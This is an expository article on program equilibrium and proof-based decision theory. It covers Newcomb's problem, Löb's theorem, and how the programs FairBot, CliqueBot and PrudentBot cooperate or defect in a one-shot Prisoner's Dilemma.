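# Agents that reason about each other by formal proof: program equilibrium, Newcomb's problem and acausal cooperation

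## The Prisoner's Dilemma, Newcomb's problem and provability

Open-source game theory studies games between programs that can read each other's source code before they act. Some of these programs only compare the two texts, while others search for a formal proof of what the other program will do and choose their action based on what they find. Decision theorists have designed similar agents for problems with a single decision-maker. Such an agent receives a description of its situation in code and looks for proofs of what follows from each option.

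The approach became known for two results. Programs that reason by proof can cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where rational players defect according to textbook game theory. They can also take one box in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a choice that somebody has already predicted. Both results depend on theorems about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, especially one that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

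### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. Each cell of the table gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better by one point either way, so it strictly dominates cooperation, and the same reasoning applies to the column player. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. The argument depends only on the order of the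 four payoffs (temptation > mutual cooperation > mutual defection > sucker's payoff), and authors use different numbers.

In a *program game*, each player submits a program instead of an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". If player 1 submits p and player 2 submits q, the actions are p(q) and q(p), and the players receive the payoffs in the table for that pair. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) requires every admissible program to halt on every admissible input. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) also allows programs that run forever, provided that the rules assign them a default action such as defection. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a pair of programs where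 neither player can gain by changing only their own program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, though Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had each described a cooperative equilibrium of this sort in the 1980s.

Two programs that always defect still form a program equilibrium, since neither player can get more than 1 against an opponent that always defects. But this is no longer the only equilibrium. The dominance argument depends on the opponent's action staying constant, and in the program game the opponent's action q(p) may change when p does. Suppose q cooperates only with programs that pass some test. The test might be identity with q's own code or, as with the program FairBot, a proof that the opponent cooperates. A player whose program passes the test and cooperates gets 2, while switching to a program that fails it brings at most 1.

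*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) restates a general result that each combination of feasible payoffs giving every player more than that player can secure alone is the outcome of some program equilibrium. In the table above, a player can secure 1 by defecting, so every feasible pair of payoffs above 1 qualifies, including very unequal pairs. The existence of a cooperative equilibrium is therefore only weak evidence that the programs in it are well designed. Designs are better judged by the range of opponents with which they reach cooperation and by whether any opponent can exploit them.

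The person who submits a program to this game can influence the opponent's action by ordinary causation, because the opponent reads the submitted code and may act differently if the code is different. Once both programs are running, nothing the submitted program outputs can change what the opponent has already read. It is then less clear whether it makes sense for the program to choose as though the opponent's action depended on its choice. Newcomb's problem isolates this question.

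### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor whose past predictions were right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. She has already left when the agent chooses.

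| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Take only B** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) lists some conditions of Newcomb's problem that are easy to overlook: the predictor is part of the physical world and does not see the future, she is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take two, and the agent has ample time to think after the contents of box B can no longer change. The last condition matters because earlier thinking might causally influence the prediction, and the two standard theories of rational choice would then conflict less.

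Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news, measured by expected utility conditional on the act. With dollars as the measure of utility, the sums are:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

So EDT takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares give the first value as $999,000 when they discuss EDT, evidently a slip, since the correct figure appears slightly later in their paper.) With these amounts, EDT favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

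Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected causal effects. Let p be the probability that box B is full. Nothing the agent does now can change p, so CDT uses the same p for both acts. Taking only box B is then worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000, so taking both is $1,000 better whatever p is. This is the dominance argument from the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the prediction in place of the other player's action.

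One-boxers point out that they leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. Causal theorists usually reply that the problem rewards irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that they can soften this reply by granting that a rational person would, before the prediction, cultivate a disposition to take one box, while maintaining that the act of taking one box is irrational. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, treats the value of such advance commitments as a clue that CDT has missed something about the structure of the problem.

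Neal notes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus. He defends taking both boxes in every scenario that could be built today. He makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor, which in his view would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. The participant then could not tell whether she was the real one or the simulated one, so even under CDT she should take only one box. Such a simulation is unrealistic for human beings but routine for programs, because anyone who has a program's code can run it.

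Two further theories were designed for cases like this. Under *functional decision theory* (FDT), an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. In Newcomb's problem, the agent therefore treats the prediction as varying with its choice. The expected values are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so an FDT agent takes one box.

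*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) goes back to Wei Dai's work in 2009. An agent that follows it chooses the policy that looks best before any observation, where a policy is a plan of what to do after each possible observation. In proof-based versions of UDT, the agent searches for proofs that link its output to the resulting utility.

FDT and EDT agree about the boxes for different reasons, and they disagree about a second puzzle, in which smoking does not cause lung cancer but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and the cancer. EDT recommends not smoking, because smoking would be evidence that the person has the lesion. CDT and FDT both recommend smoking to a person who enjoys it. For Yudkowsky and Soares, the lesion is only correlated with the decision, whereas the predictor has a model of the decision procedure itself. They compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators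 on opposite sides of the globe, which both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 although neither causes the other to do so. When two agents' choices depend on each other in this way, with no causal path from one choice to the other, the dependence is *acausal*.

An agent that follows FDT has to consider what would happen if its decision procedure gave an output that logic rules out. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and they call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. Formal proof is a candidate for the missing account. An agent can look for a proof of a sentence of the form "if my output is a, then the utility is u", instead of imagining that 6288 + 1048 came out differently. This leaves open whether provable sentences of this kind are a good guide to action.

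The two puzzles are related because in both, what another party does depends on how one decides. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor acts on a forecast of the decision, and in a program game, the opponent can act on a proof of what the program will output. David Lewis argued in 1979 that a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins is a Newcomb problem. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the version with exchanged source code "analogous to Newcomb's problem".

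### Programs and proofs as numbers

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. It consists of a few principles about zero, successor, addition and multiplication, together with mathematical induction. PA has no symbols for programs or proofs, but in 1931 Kurt Gödel got around this by coding them as numbers. One way is to assign each symbol a number, code a string of symbols as a single number by using the symbols' numbers as exponents of successive primes, and code a sequence of strings the same way. The number for a formula φ is called its *Gödel number*.

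A proof in PA is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule, so a proof can be checked mechanically. Under the coding, "p codes a correct proof of the formula with number x" is a relation between numbers that can be expressed in the language of PA. The sentence "some number p codes a correct proof of φ" is therefore a statement about natural numbers, usually abbreviated □φ.

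Programs can be treated the same way. A completed run is a finite record of steps, so "program X, given the code of Y, outputs cooperate" can be written as "some number codes a run of X on the code of Y that ends in cooperate". Barasz and colleagues do without runs and define agents as formulas with one free variable. X plays against Y by having Y's Gödel number, which serves as its source code, substituted for the variable in X. X cooperates if the resulting sentence X(Y) is true and defects if it is false.

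The substitution makes proofs about agents much tidier. It also allows agents that no computer could run, since no algorithm can decide, for every sentence, whether PA proves it. An agent that must answer in finite time has to limit its search for proofs.

A program that examines what its opponent does *against it* needs a description of itself. It cannot simply contain a full copy of its own text, because the copy would need a copy inside it, and so on. It can contain a recipe for the text instead. An English version runs:

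> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Following this instruction produces an exact copy of the instruction, including the quotation. Programmers call a program that reproduces its own source this way a *quine*, and the technique *quining*. A program that can rebuild its source can also do more than print it, such as search for proofs about it. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees this kind of self-reference for computable functions in general. The *diagonal lemma* does the same for formulas. For any formula C(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence B such that PA proves B ↔ C(n), where n is the Gödel number of B. Oesterheld remarks that the results are the same if each program is instead given its own source code from outside.

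### The rules of provability

"PA proves φ" and "□φ" are easy to confuse. The first, written PA ⊢ φ, is a claim about PA, made from outside it, that some finite proof in PA ends with φ. The second is a sentence of arithmetic, so it can appear as a line in PA's proofs, as Levine (2026) stresses in *Math for AI Safety*. A mathematician who trusts PA will believe "if □φ, then φ" for every φ, but for most sentences of interest, PA does not prove it.

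*Provability logic*, or GL after Gödel and Löb, collects the laws that govern □. Beyond ordinary propositional reasoning, its rules are these, with ⊢ short for "PA proves":

- **Necessitation:** if ⊢ φ, then ⊢ □φ. If a proof exists, PA can verify it step by step.
- **Distribution:** ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ). Given proofs of φ → χ and of φ, one more step gives a proof of χ, and PA can confirm as much.
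- **Provability of provability:** ⊢ □φ → □□φ. This is necessitation as a sentence within PA.
- **Löb's axiom:** ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □φ. This is the theorem of the next few paragraphs in the same internal form.

Necessitation applies only to sentences provable in PA. It does not justify φ → □φ, since a sentence may be true without having a proof. The third rule is redundant, because it follows from Löb's axiom, but it is convenient to state separately.

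The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sets out two facts that make GL a practical tool. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL is complete for PA, meaning that a modal formula is a theorem of GL exactly when PA proves every arithmetical sentence of that form. GL is also decidable, so a mechanical procedure can determine whether a given formula is a theorem, although no such procedure exists for PA. When formulas of GL specify how two agents behave, a computer can therefore work out what they do to each other without searching through proofs in PA.

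### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about a curious relative of Gödel's famous sentence. Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own *un*provability, and PA, if consistent, does not prove it. What about a sentence equivalent to its own provability? It might seem that such a sentence could go either way. Löb's answer was that PA proves it, and he obtained this from something more general:

**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

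For the proof, assume that PA ⊢ □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". Each of the following lines is a theorem of PA.

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). This is the fixed point from the diagonal lemma.
2. ψ → (□ψ → φ). One half of line 1.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)). Necessitation on line 2.
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). Distribution on line 3.
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). Distribution again, inside line 4.
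6. □ψ → □□ψ. Provability of provability.
7. □ψ → □φ. From lines 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ. The assumption.
9. □ψ → φ. From lines 7 and 8.
10. ψ. Line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1, so the left-hand side follows.
11. □ψ. Necessitation on line 10.
12. φ. From lines 9 and 11.

The proof never uses Löb's axiom, so it is not circular. It does not use the assumption about φ until line 8, so the first seven lines hold for any sentence φ. They show that if ψ is provable, then φ is too.

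By Löb's theorem, PA proves the step from "φ is provable" (□φ) to φ only if it also proves φ. Agents that act on proofs can use this. Let φ be a sentence about what certain programs do, and suppose that the programs' code makes φ true whenever a proof of φ exists. This can be proved in PA from the code, so PA ⊢ □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ φ. The programs then find the proof and act on it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this work began, announced Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to the theorem in *New report* (2015). LaVictoire describes the theorem as the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe.

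Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, written ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is logically equivalent to ¬□⊥, "PA does not prove a contradiction", which means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA proves a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency.

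This limit affects even very simple programs. Consider a program that always defects, and let θ be the false sentence that it cooperates with some particular opponent. PA easily proves ¬θ, but it cannot prove ¬□θ, which says that PA has no proof of θ. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including θ, so a proof of ¬□θ would amount to a proof that PA is consistent, which PA cannot provide.

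Adding to PA the axiom that PA is consistent gives a stronger system, PA+1, which does prove ¬□θ. PA+2 adds to PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. An agent has to reason in one of these stronger systems if its decision depends on the *absence* of a proof in PA, for instance because its opponent defects when it finds no such proof.

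## CliqueBot and FairBot: recognising a copy or proving cooperation

### Cooperation between exact copies

The simplest program that escapes mutual defection cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own, character for character, and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues named it *CliqueBot* because it cooperates only with the clique of its own copies. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues trace the idea to McAfee, who gave a formula in the language of recursion theory in 1984, and to Howard, who wrote a version in BASIC in 1988. Tennenholtz arrived at the same program from computer science in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). He credited the idea to John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

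Suppose both players submit CliqueBot. The texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If player 1 submits any other text, player 2's CliqueBot defects, so player 1 gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. The same holds for player 2, so two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium.

CliqueBot is also *unexploitable*, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It cooperates only with copies of itself, and they cooperate in return.

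### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Tennenholtz extended the comparison of texts from the Prisoner's Dilemma to every finite game. He proved that program equilibria can produce any combination of strategies, including random ones, that gives each player at least their *threat point*. This is the lowest payoff the other players can force on a player who responds as well as possible. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, after a similar result for repeated games that was well known in the field before anyone published it.

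The proof uses a single program that all players submit. It contains each player's agreed strategy and, for each player, the strategies the others can use to hold that player to the threat point. The program compares the other players' texts with its own. If they all match, it plays the agreed strategy for its own position. If one player's text is different, it plays its part in punishing that player. A player who deviates then gets at most the threat point, which is no better than the agreed payoff.

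In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat point is 1 and the punishment is defection. Suppose the shared program makes the column player always cooperate and the row player cooperate with probability 0.6. The row player then expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4, and the column player expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2. Although this arrangement favours the row player, the column player has no reason to leave it, because they would get at most 1 with any other program.

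In a repeated game, players punish a deviation in later rounds. Here there is only one round, but the programs can punish a deviation within it because they read each other's code before they act.

Tennenholtz's programs can randomise, but each does so independently of the other, which puts some outcomes out of reach. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, illustrate the problem with a game in which each player can fight or relinquish:

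| | Other fights | Other relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

If a fair coin decided who fights and who relinquishes, each player would expect 5. If the players instead randomised independently, each fighting with probability p, each would expect 2p² + 10p(1 − p), which is at most 3.125 (at p = 5/8).

Kalai and colleagues close the gap with a lottery that the players control jointly. Each player submits a description of a lottery over outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the descriptions agree, the fractional part of the two numbers' sum selects the outcome. In the game above, a result below ½ could mean that player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes, and any other result the reverse. If either player picks a number at random, the result is uniformly random whatever the other picks, so neither can rig the draw.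 If the descriptions disagree, the players take their fallback actions, which each has drawn from the strategy that holds the other to the threat point.

Kalai and colleagues use this device to obtain every feasible pair of payoffs that gives both players at least their threat points, including pairs that need correlated randomisation. Commitment is also voluntary in their model. A player can instead choose an action in the original game, and the other player's device cannot react to which action they chose.

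They concede that their equilibria still require a lot of coordination, which they find hard to imagine without communication, because both players have to name the same lottery out of many. CliqueBot is even harder to coordinate on, because the players have to agree on every character of its source code.

### How a comment ends cooperation

Adding a comment to source code doesn't change what the program does, but Arbital's *Modal combat* points out that a change this harmless makes CliqueBots stop cooperating with each other. Extra spaces have the same effect, which Howard had already noted, according to *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013). Two CliqueBots that use different Gödel numberings also defect against each other. In each case both players get 1 instead of 2, even though their programmers had the same idea.

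CliqueBot defects against any program whose text differs from its own, even one that behaves identically. Suppose a programmer copies CliqueBot and adds a comment, but has the new program still compare opponents with the original text. The new program then does exactly what the original does against every opponent. When the two meet, the new program finds a match and cooperates, while the original finds a mismatch and defects, so the new program gets 0.

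An author can let the program cooperate with more opponents by giving it a list of acceptable texts, as long as the programs on the list cooperate in return. The economist Nakayama proved that there are "kinship-recognizing" programs, which cooperate with a whole class of similar programs, where similarity is some computable relation. But an author still has to choose the list or relation beforehand, and two authors who have never heard of each other are unlikely to choose the same one.

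It would be better to cooperate with every program that *behaves* like one's own, but van der Hoek and colleagues observe that no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike. Cooperation also doesn't require the programs to behave alike, since a player who wants mutual cooperation needs to know only what the opponent does in this match.

### The regress of simulation

The obvious way to find out what a program does is to run it. An agent could run its opponent, giving it the agent's own source code as input, and copy the result. This agent cooperates with a program that always cooperates (*CooperateBot*) and defects against one that always defects (*DefectBot*).

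When two simulators, A and B, play each other, neither ever produces an action. To choose an action, A runs B on A's code. The simulated B begins by running A on B's code, and this simulated A begins by running B again, so the simulations nest forever. If the rules exclude programs that may run forever, the simulator is not allowed. If the rules treat programs that do not halt as defecting, both players get 1. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this infinite regress by using simulators that occasionally act without simulating anything.

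One could also drop the simulation and ask which pairs of actions fit both programs' instructions. Van der Hoek and colleagues develop this approach for programs that resemble decision trees. They call an outcome *coherent* if the conditions in each player's program justify every decision that player makes. If two players each intend to match the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both coherent. If one intends to match and the other to do the opposite, no outcome is coherent. Kalai and colleagues give a commercial example of the second case, in which two retailers each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, so no pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements.

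Barasz and colleagues object that a method that gives several answers in some cases and none in others is not an algorithm. A program has to output one action, so it needs a way to get information about the opponent's output without running the opponent step by step or leaving the choice between two coherent outcomes open. A search for proofs can meet both requirements.

### FairBot

*FairBot* cooperates if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. Otherwise it defects. Writing FB for FairBot and X(Y) = C for the sentence "X cooperates with Y", its definition is that for every opponent X:

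FB(X) = C ↔ □[X(FB) = C]

FairBot has to refer to its own code, which the diagonal lemma permits. Its search for a proof has no length limit, so this FairBot is a formula and not a program that anyone could run.

FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, that is, if PA proves only true sentences about the natural numbers. If FairBot cooperates with X, then by definition PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Since PA is sound, X does cooperate. So FairBot never cooperates while its opponent defects, and it never receives the payoff of 0.

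This argument takes place outside PA. For a particular opponent X, the guarantee is the sentence "if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then X cooperates with FairBot", which has the form □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this sentence only if it proves φ. So when X defects against FairBot, PA cannot prove the guarantee if it is consistent, although a person who trusts PA can still verify that FairBot is safe.

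PA proves that DefectBot defects, so if PA is consistent, it does not also prove that DefectBot cooperates. FairBot therefore finds no proof of cooperation and defects, and both players get 1.

### Two proofs that FairBot cooperates with itself

Two FairBots avoid the regress that two simulators face, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other does. This is possible because a proof about a program's output does not have to follow the program's run step by step, and Löb's theorem provides such a proof of mutual cooperation.

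Let φ be the sentence FB(FB) = C.

1. PA ⊢ □φ → φ. If there is a proof that FairBot cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot finds it and cooperates. PA can verify this from FairBot's definition.
2. PA ⊢ φ, by Löb's theorem.

So PA proves that FairBot cooperates with itself. FairBot's search finds this proof, and both players get 2.

The brevity of this argument depends on the fact that the two players are the same program. Because of this, one sentence describes both what FairBot does and what it tries to prove about its opponent. Barasz and colleagues call this a "tidy logical accident" and give a second proof that does without it. Suppose the players submit different implementations, FB₁ and FB₂. Let A be the sentence that FB₁ cooperates with FB₂, and let B be the sentence that FB₂ cooperates with FB₁. FB₂ cooperates if it finds a proof of A, and FB₁ cooperates if it finds a proof of B. Each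 of these lines is a theorem of PA:

1. (□A → B) ∧ (□B → A). This follows from the two definitions.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). From line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof of a conjunction yields a proof of each part.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). From lines 3 and 2.
5. A ∧ B. Löb's theorem, applied to line 4.

The proof that both implementations cooperate uses only the fact that each cooperates *if* it finds a proof of the other's cooperation. Neither therefore has to establish that the other is a copy, or even that it is a FairBot in every respect. FairBot is unexploitable because it cooperates *only if* it finds such a proof, but the proof of mutual cooperation doesn't need this condition.

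Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that FairBot cooperates with itself, in an unpublished draft called *Self-referential algorithms for cooperation in one-shot games*, which LaVictoire and colleagues date to 2012. Barasz and colleagues reproduced his proof with his permission. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since formalised cooperation of this kind in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs.

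Two FairBots are also in program equilibrium. Against FairBot, a program that cooperates gets at most 2, and one that defects gets 1, because FairBot never cooperates with a defector. No replacement can therefore earn more than the 2 that FairBot earns. This equilibrium is more robust than CliqueBot's, since a player can switch to another implementation of FairBot and still earn 2.

### Why two FairBots do not both defect

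Considered alone, the two FairBots' instructions are as consistent with mutual defection as with mutual cooperation. If neither found a proof that the other would cooperate, both would defect, and both would have followed their instructions. The same ambiguity arises when two players each intend to match the other.

Two FairBots would both defect only if PA had no proof that they both cooperate. Löb's theorem shows that such a proof exists. FairBot searches through all proofs, so it finds this one and cooperates. Barasz and colleagues add in a footnote that the positive criterion for action breaks the symmetry between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. FairBot searches for a proof of *cooperation* and defects if it finds none.

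Swapping cooperation and defection in FairBot's definition shows why the default action matters. Let the *mirror program*, M, defect if PA proves that its opponent defects against it, and cooperate otherwise. Informally, M also treats others as they treat it, and it looks more generous than FairBot because it cooperates by default. Let δ be the sentence "M defects against M". If PA proves δ, then M finds the proof and defects, which makes δ true. PA can verify this from M's definition, so PA ⊢ □δ → δ. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ δ. M therefore finds the proof and defects against itself, and both players get 1.

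The effect can occur with only one player. *AI cooperation in practice*, an earlier post by Slepnev, opens with a puzzle about a program that checks all proofs up to some enormous length. The program returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and 0 if it doesn't. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that it returns 1. If the two numbers are swapped, the same argument shows that it returns 0. In all these cases, the programmer determines the outcome by choosing which sentence the program tries to prove.

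The mirror program M also does badly against FairBot, which cooperates with M only if PA proves that M cooperates. M cooperates exactly when PA has no proof that FairBot defects, so PA would have to prove that no such proof exists. If PA is consistent, it cannot do this, because proving this would also prove that PA is consistent. FairBot therefore finds no proof that M cooperates, and defects.

M looks for a proof that FairBot defects. FairBot defects exactly when PA has no proof that M cooperates, so proving that FairBot defects would also require PA to prove that it lacks a proof. M finds no proof and cooperates by default, so FairBot gets 3 and M gets 0. M's default of cooperating thus fails to produce cooperation with its own copy and also exposes it to exploitation.

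### What FairBots must share

The proof with FB₁ and FB₂ refers only to what the programs do, so it still works when they differ in ways that would stop CliqueBot from cooperating. The two FairBots may use different programming languages, Gödel numberings or comments. *Loebian cooperation version 2*, the post in which Slepnev presented parts of his draft, makes the same point about programs that check proofs instead of comparing texts.

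The two FairBots may even search for proofs in different formal systems. Barasz and colleagues require only a common core, a system S that satisfies three conditions:

- Löb's theorem holds for S.
- Whatever S proves, both FairBots' own systems prove too.
- S proves that the previous condition holds.

Suppose S proves A ∧ B. Both FairBots' systems then prove it too, so both programs find the proofs they are searching for and cooperate, which makes A ∧ B true. This argument can be formalised in S, so S proves "if A ∧ B is provable in S, then A ∧ B". By Löb's theorem, S proves A ∧ B, so both FairBots cooperate.

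The two systems can even contradict each other. One FairBot may use PA+1, which adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, while the other uses PA plus the axiom that PA is *in*consistent. Both systems still contain PA, which can serve as the common core.

The second of these FairBots does cooperate with the first, but it can now be exploited. Suppose an opponent cooperates if and only if PA proves a contradiction. The system with the axiom that PA is inconsistent proves that this opponent cooperates, so the FairBot that uses this system cooperates too. But PA is consistent (as almost all mathematicians believe), so the opponent defects and the FairBot gets 0. The system is consistent if PA is, but it is not sound, and the proof that FairBot is unexploitable needs soundness.

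The common core must also be able to prove from the opponent's code that the opponent would cooperate after finding a proof. If the code is too obscure for this, FairBot may not cooperate, however well the opponent behaves. Each player also has to receive the other's true source code. Barasz and colleagues single out this perfectly reliable exchange as the most artificial part of the setting.

### FairBot and the unconditional cooperator

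FairBot's main weakness is that it cooperates with CooperateBot. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, so FairBot cooperates too and gets 2. It would get 3 by defecting, since CooperateBot would still cooperate. Both players get the cooperative payoff, but the pair is not a program equilibrium, because the player who submitted FairBot would gain by submitting DefectBot instead.

The table gives the payoff to the program in each row, derived from the definitions and proofs above for a single version of each program.

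| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | Mirror program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Mirror program** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

CliqueBot earns the 3 points against CooperateBot that FairBot forgoes, but only because it defects against every program that isn't a copy of itself. It does not detect that CooperateBot would cooperate regardless. FairBot checks whether its opponent cooperates, but not whether that cooperation is conditional.

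Barasz and colleagues argue that readers who consider it a virtue to cooperate with a trusting opponent are picturing the program as a person. They describe somebody with a cold who must decide whether to go out and risk infecting friends. The cold virus could mutate into something that puts its host in hospital, with a small chance of a wider outbreak, but it almost certainly will not. With suitable payoffs, the patient and the virus are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot. Nobody would conclude that the patient should cooperate with the virus by spreading it.

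The example is facetious, as they admit, but it supports the more general claim that many things in the world would count as CooperateBots if one described them as players. The reply is weaker when the player cares about the unconditional cooperator's welfare, but then the payoffs should already include this concern, and the game may no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the payoffs are those in the table, FairBot gives up a point and gets nothing in return, and Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to gain that point.

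## PrudentBot and the theory of modal agents

### A second search

PrudentBot adds a second search to FairBot's, to test whether the opponent ever holds back. Barasz and colleagues, who began this work at a MIRI workshop in Berkeley in April 2013, chose DefectBot as the test case. *PrudentBot* cooperates with an opponent X if both of the following hold, and otherwise defects:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
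- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

Since the extra axiom of PA+1 is ¬□⊥, it proves a sentence φ exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥ → φ. A single kind of box is therefore enough to write down both searches. With PB for PrudentBot and DB for DefectBot, the definition is:

PB(X) = C ↔ □[X(PB) = C] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → X(DB) = D)

The first search makes PrudentBot unexploitable, by the same argument as for FairBot.

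Against CooperateBot, the first search succeeds and the second fails. CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot, so the claim that it defects against DefectBot is false and can't be proved. PrudentBot therefore defects and gets 3.

The match with FairBot (FB) takes one more step, because the second search concerns a different match, FairBot against DefectBot. FairBot defects in that match if PA is consistent. PA+1 has this as an axiom, so the second search succeeds. PA can verify that it does, which leaves only the first search in PrudentBot's definition:

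- PB(FB) = C ↔ □[FB(PB) = C]
- FB(PB) = C ↔ □[PB(FB) = C]

These lines are the premises of the earlier proof that two different FairBots cooperate, so Löb's theorem gives mutual cooperation. Like FairBot, PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, and PA+1 proves that it does, so by the same argument PrudentBot cooperates with a copy of itself.

PrudentBot thus earns 3 against CooperateBot and the mirror program, 2 against FairBot and itself, and 1 against DefectBot and CliqueBot. It does at least as well as FairBot against each of these opponents.

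Two PrudentBots, or a PrudentBot and a FairBot, form a program equilibrium for the same reason as two FairBots. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* points out that the mixed pair is also a *strong* Nash equilibrium, meaning that the players cannot improve on it even by changing their programs together. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong equilibrium, since two defectors would both gain by switching to cooperation.

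### Why the second search needs PA+1

Suppose PrudentBot used PA for both searches. To cooperate with FairBot, it would need a proof in PA that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot does defect, but only because its proof search fails, and PA cannot prove that the search fails. The modified PrudentBot would therefore defect against FairBot. It would also defect against its own copy, because that copy's defection against DefectBot also depends on a failed search.

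Using PA+1 for both searches recreates the same problem one level up. This version defects against DefectBot because PA+1 has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that this version defects requires the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 cannot prove, so the second search has to use a stronger system than the first.

PrudentBot's second search can use a system stronger than PA+1. Barasz and colleagues note that a much higher PA+n would let PrudentBot cooperate with more agents without making it less safe. For example, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 defects against DefectBot, but proving this takes PA+2. The standard PrudentBot therefore finds no such proof, and both players get a payoff of 1. A PrudentBot that used PA+2 in its second search would cooperate with this FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot. It would be just as safe as the standard version because safety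 depends only on the first search.

### Should a program exploit CooperateBot?

The cold-virus example supports the view that nobody owes an unconditional cooperator anything. Barasz and colleagues also quote the economist Ken Binmore, who wrote in 1987 that "rational behavior should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents". (Binmore himself rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.)

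A footnote limits the virus argument. If a virus could predict what its host would do and mutate accordingly, one might well negotiate with it. Such a virus would no longer be a CooperateBot, since its action would depend on its prediction of the host's action. The case for defecting therefore covers only opponents whose cooperation does not depend on what one does. PrudentBot's second search tries to establish this independence.

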